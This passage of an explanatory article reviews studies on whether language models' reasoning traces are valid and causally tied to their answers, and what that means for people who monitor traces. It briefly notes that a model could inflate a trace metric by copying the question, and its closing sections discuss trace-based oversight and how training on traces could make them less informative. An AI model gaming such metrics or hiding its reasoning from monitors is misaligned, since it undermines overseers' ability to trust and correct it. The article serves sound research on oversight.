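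Two training changes kept the traces useful on tasks where both measures had been close to zero. The first was to fine-tune the model on a small number of traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and final accuracy improved. The second was to add either measure to the outcome reward. Rewarding one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when the team removed any paraphrase of the question before testing.

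Neither measure tests validity. The shelf trace would probably count as sufficient, because a reader who followed it would reach 3 with or without the question. Causal importance also can't show that the model relied on what the steps mean. If a model needs the extra computation that writing tokens allows, cutting the trace short will change its answer even if the tokens are meaningless. Altering a step and checking whether the answer changes to match would give better evidence of whether the model relied on the step's meaning.

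A model can therefore benefit from invalid traces, as the iGSM model trained on partly scrambled traces did, and it may also write valid traces that have little causal effect on its answers.

### Does outcome training favor valid steps anyway?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does. Suppose a share *p* of the model's traces are valid. A valid trace leads to the right answer with probability α, and an invalid one with probability β. In large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

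valid traces: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

invalid traces: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 30% of traces are valid, α is 0.9 and β is 0.4, valid traces get an average advantage of +0.70 and invalid ones −0.30. Training then favors valid reasoning without any step labels, as long as valid traces lead to right answers more often.

But this holds only on average. In the example, any solution with a right answer gets an advantage of +0.90, even if its trace is invalid. If a shortcut produces right answers as often as sound reasoning does, α equals β and training does not favor either.

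The maze experiment shows that the condition isn't always enough to make valid traces more common. Averaged over all maze types, about 97% of the random-walls model's valid traces came with a right path before GRPO, compared with about 10% of its invalid ones. The theorem predicts that the share of valid traces should rise, but it fell from 39.7% to 32.8%. The theorem describes the average push on each kind of trace, but a network's traces all depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing some can change others in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

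Wen and colleagues' own experiment supports their view with a much larger model. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training and counted a solution as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. The trained model was more likely to produce at least one such solution in *K* attempts, for every *K* up to 1,024. When only the answer counted, the untrained model caught up after enough attempts, which suggests that many of the untrained model's extra right answers came from faulty reasoning. The result depends on an 8-billion-parameter model's judgments of the reasoning, though the team checked some of them by hand.

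Outcome training can also overcome bad examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions with deliberate errors, such as a wrong operator or an invented number. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. As the share of corrupted examples rose from none to all, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. In two-thirds of the corrupted versions the final answers were wrong too, so invalid steps caused only part of that fall. GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60%, however bad the examples had been.

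In one run, the model first trained on eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO it reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it started from correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly teach the model how to lay out a solution, and that it learns to reason during reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures don't show whether its final traces were valid. The model may have learned sound methods from outcome rewards, as Wen and colleagues would predict.

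Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can also contain useful steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written traces with wrong final answers can work better than fine-tuning on correct traces written by people. Its explanation is that the model-written traces are closer to what the model in training would already write. They may also contain many sound steps.

### How far do the results extend?

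The maze and iGSM models were tiny by current standards and were not trained on ordinary text. Tests on larger, pretrained models gave different results. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 uniform mazes, with the search traces written in English.

| Training traces | Uniform mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
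| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the original model, which had solved 1.3% of the uniform mazes. But fine-tuning without traces helped about as much, and adding swapped traces made the results on caves much worse. Correct traces gave a large advantage in mazes with long corridors.

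The question-answering results changed in a similar way with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On CoTemp QA, training on correct traces led to 82.0% right answers and training on incorrect ones to 79.3%, whereas incorrect traces had led to more right answers with the two smaller models. Training without traces was again best, at 82.9%. These two experiments weaken the claim that validity doesn't matter, though they can't show that it always matters more in larger models.

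Problem length may explain why swapped traces worked for small models in mazes but failed in iGSM. Puduppully and colleagues note that the unfamiliar mazes had a different structure but the same size, while the harder iGSM problems required more operations in sequence. A long sequence forces the model to store intermediate results in its trace, and a trace from another problem can't hold them. This would also explain why Yu and colleagues found that traces mattered on hard mathematics problems but not on puzzles the model could answer directly.

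An invalid trace doesn't prove that the model failed to reason, either. A model may do the right calculation internally and then write the wrong name for one of the quantities. When two quantities in an iGSM problem have the same value, the checker can identify which one the model named, but not which one it used. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure whether the traces faithfully recorded the model's computation.

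Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that researchers should stop treating the text before an answer as reasoning or thinking. In their view, parts of the text may make sense to people, but this may be an accident of the training data, and nobody should use the text to decide whether to trust an answer. Much of their evidence comes from the maze and question-answering studies, which their own group at Arizona State University carried out. Kambhampati is also an author of the iGSM study, so these three results are less independent than they look. Yu and colleagues, who are from a different group, reach a more limited conclusion, that whether a trace matters to the answer depends on the task and the training.

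### What this means for people who read traces

Some developers and safety researchers read traces to look for mistakes or bad intentions, so they need to know when a trace is informative. Reliable traces on familiar tasks don't guarantee reliable traces on harder ones. The iGSM model's traces became less reliable as the problems got harder, even though it had learned only from valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything. A trace is likely to be more informative when the model can't solve the task without it, but even then it may contain errors.

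Features that look like careful thought can also come from the training data. Earlier researchers had taken the short solutions of iGSM models as a sign of planning, since the models calculated only what the question required. Puduppully and colleagues found that this depended on the training examples. On problems with 15 operations, 99.9% of traces contained no unnecessary quantities when the model had learned from minimal solutions, but only 40% did when it had learned from solutions that calculated everything. When they changed only the question in a problem, the model sometimes included steps that only the original question needed, which suggests that it was partly following a familiar sequence of steps. A long trace is not reliable evidence of careful thought either. The uniform-maze model solved only 5 of 100 mazes with no walls in the way, and it often filled its entire context with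 search steps.

People's impressions of a trace are a poor guide to how useful it is for training a model. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-R1's long traces scored lowest for how well they explained the answer, at 3.3, and the short correct traces scored highest, at 4.9. Yet fine-tuning on the R1 traces gave the most accurate answers for nearly every model. Kambhampati and colleagues describe another study in which seeing a trace or its summary made people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

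They recommend checking the solution itself. That works for a maze, where a program can follow the path, but not for the tasks that first motivated process supervision, because nobody can check their answers. Nwadike and colleagues add that a bad step can do damage even when the final answer is right, for example when a student learns from the trace or a software agent acts on it. In those cases the steps need checking whether or not the model relied on them.

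The experiments suggest that oversight should include testing a trace as well as reading it. A developer can cut the trace short, change a step, or measure how well the model does when it writes no trace, and repeat these tests on harder tasks than the model saw in training. Researchers also worry that training models on the content of their traces could make the traces less informative about what the models are doing.
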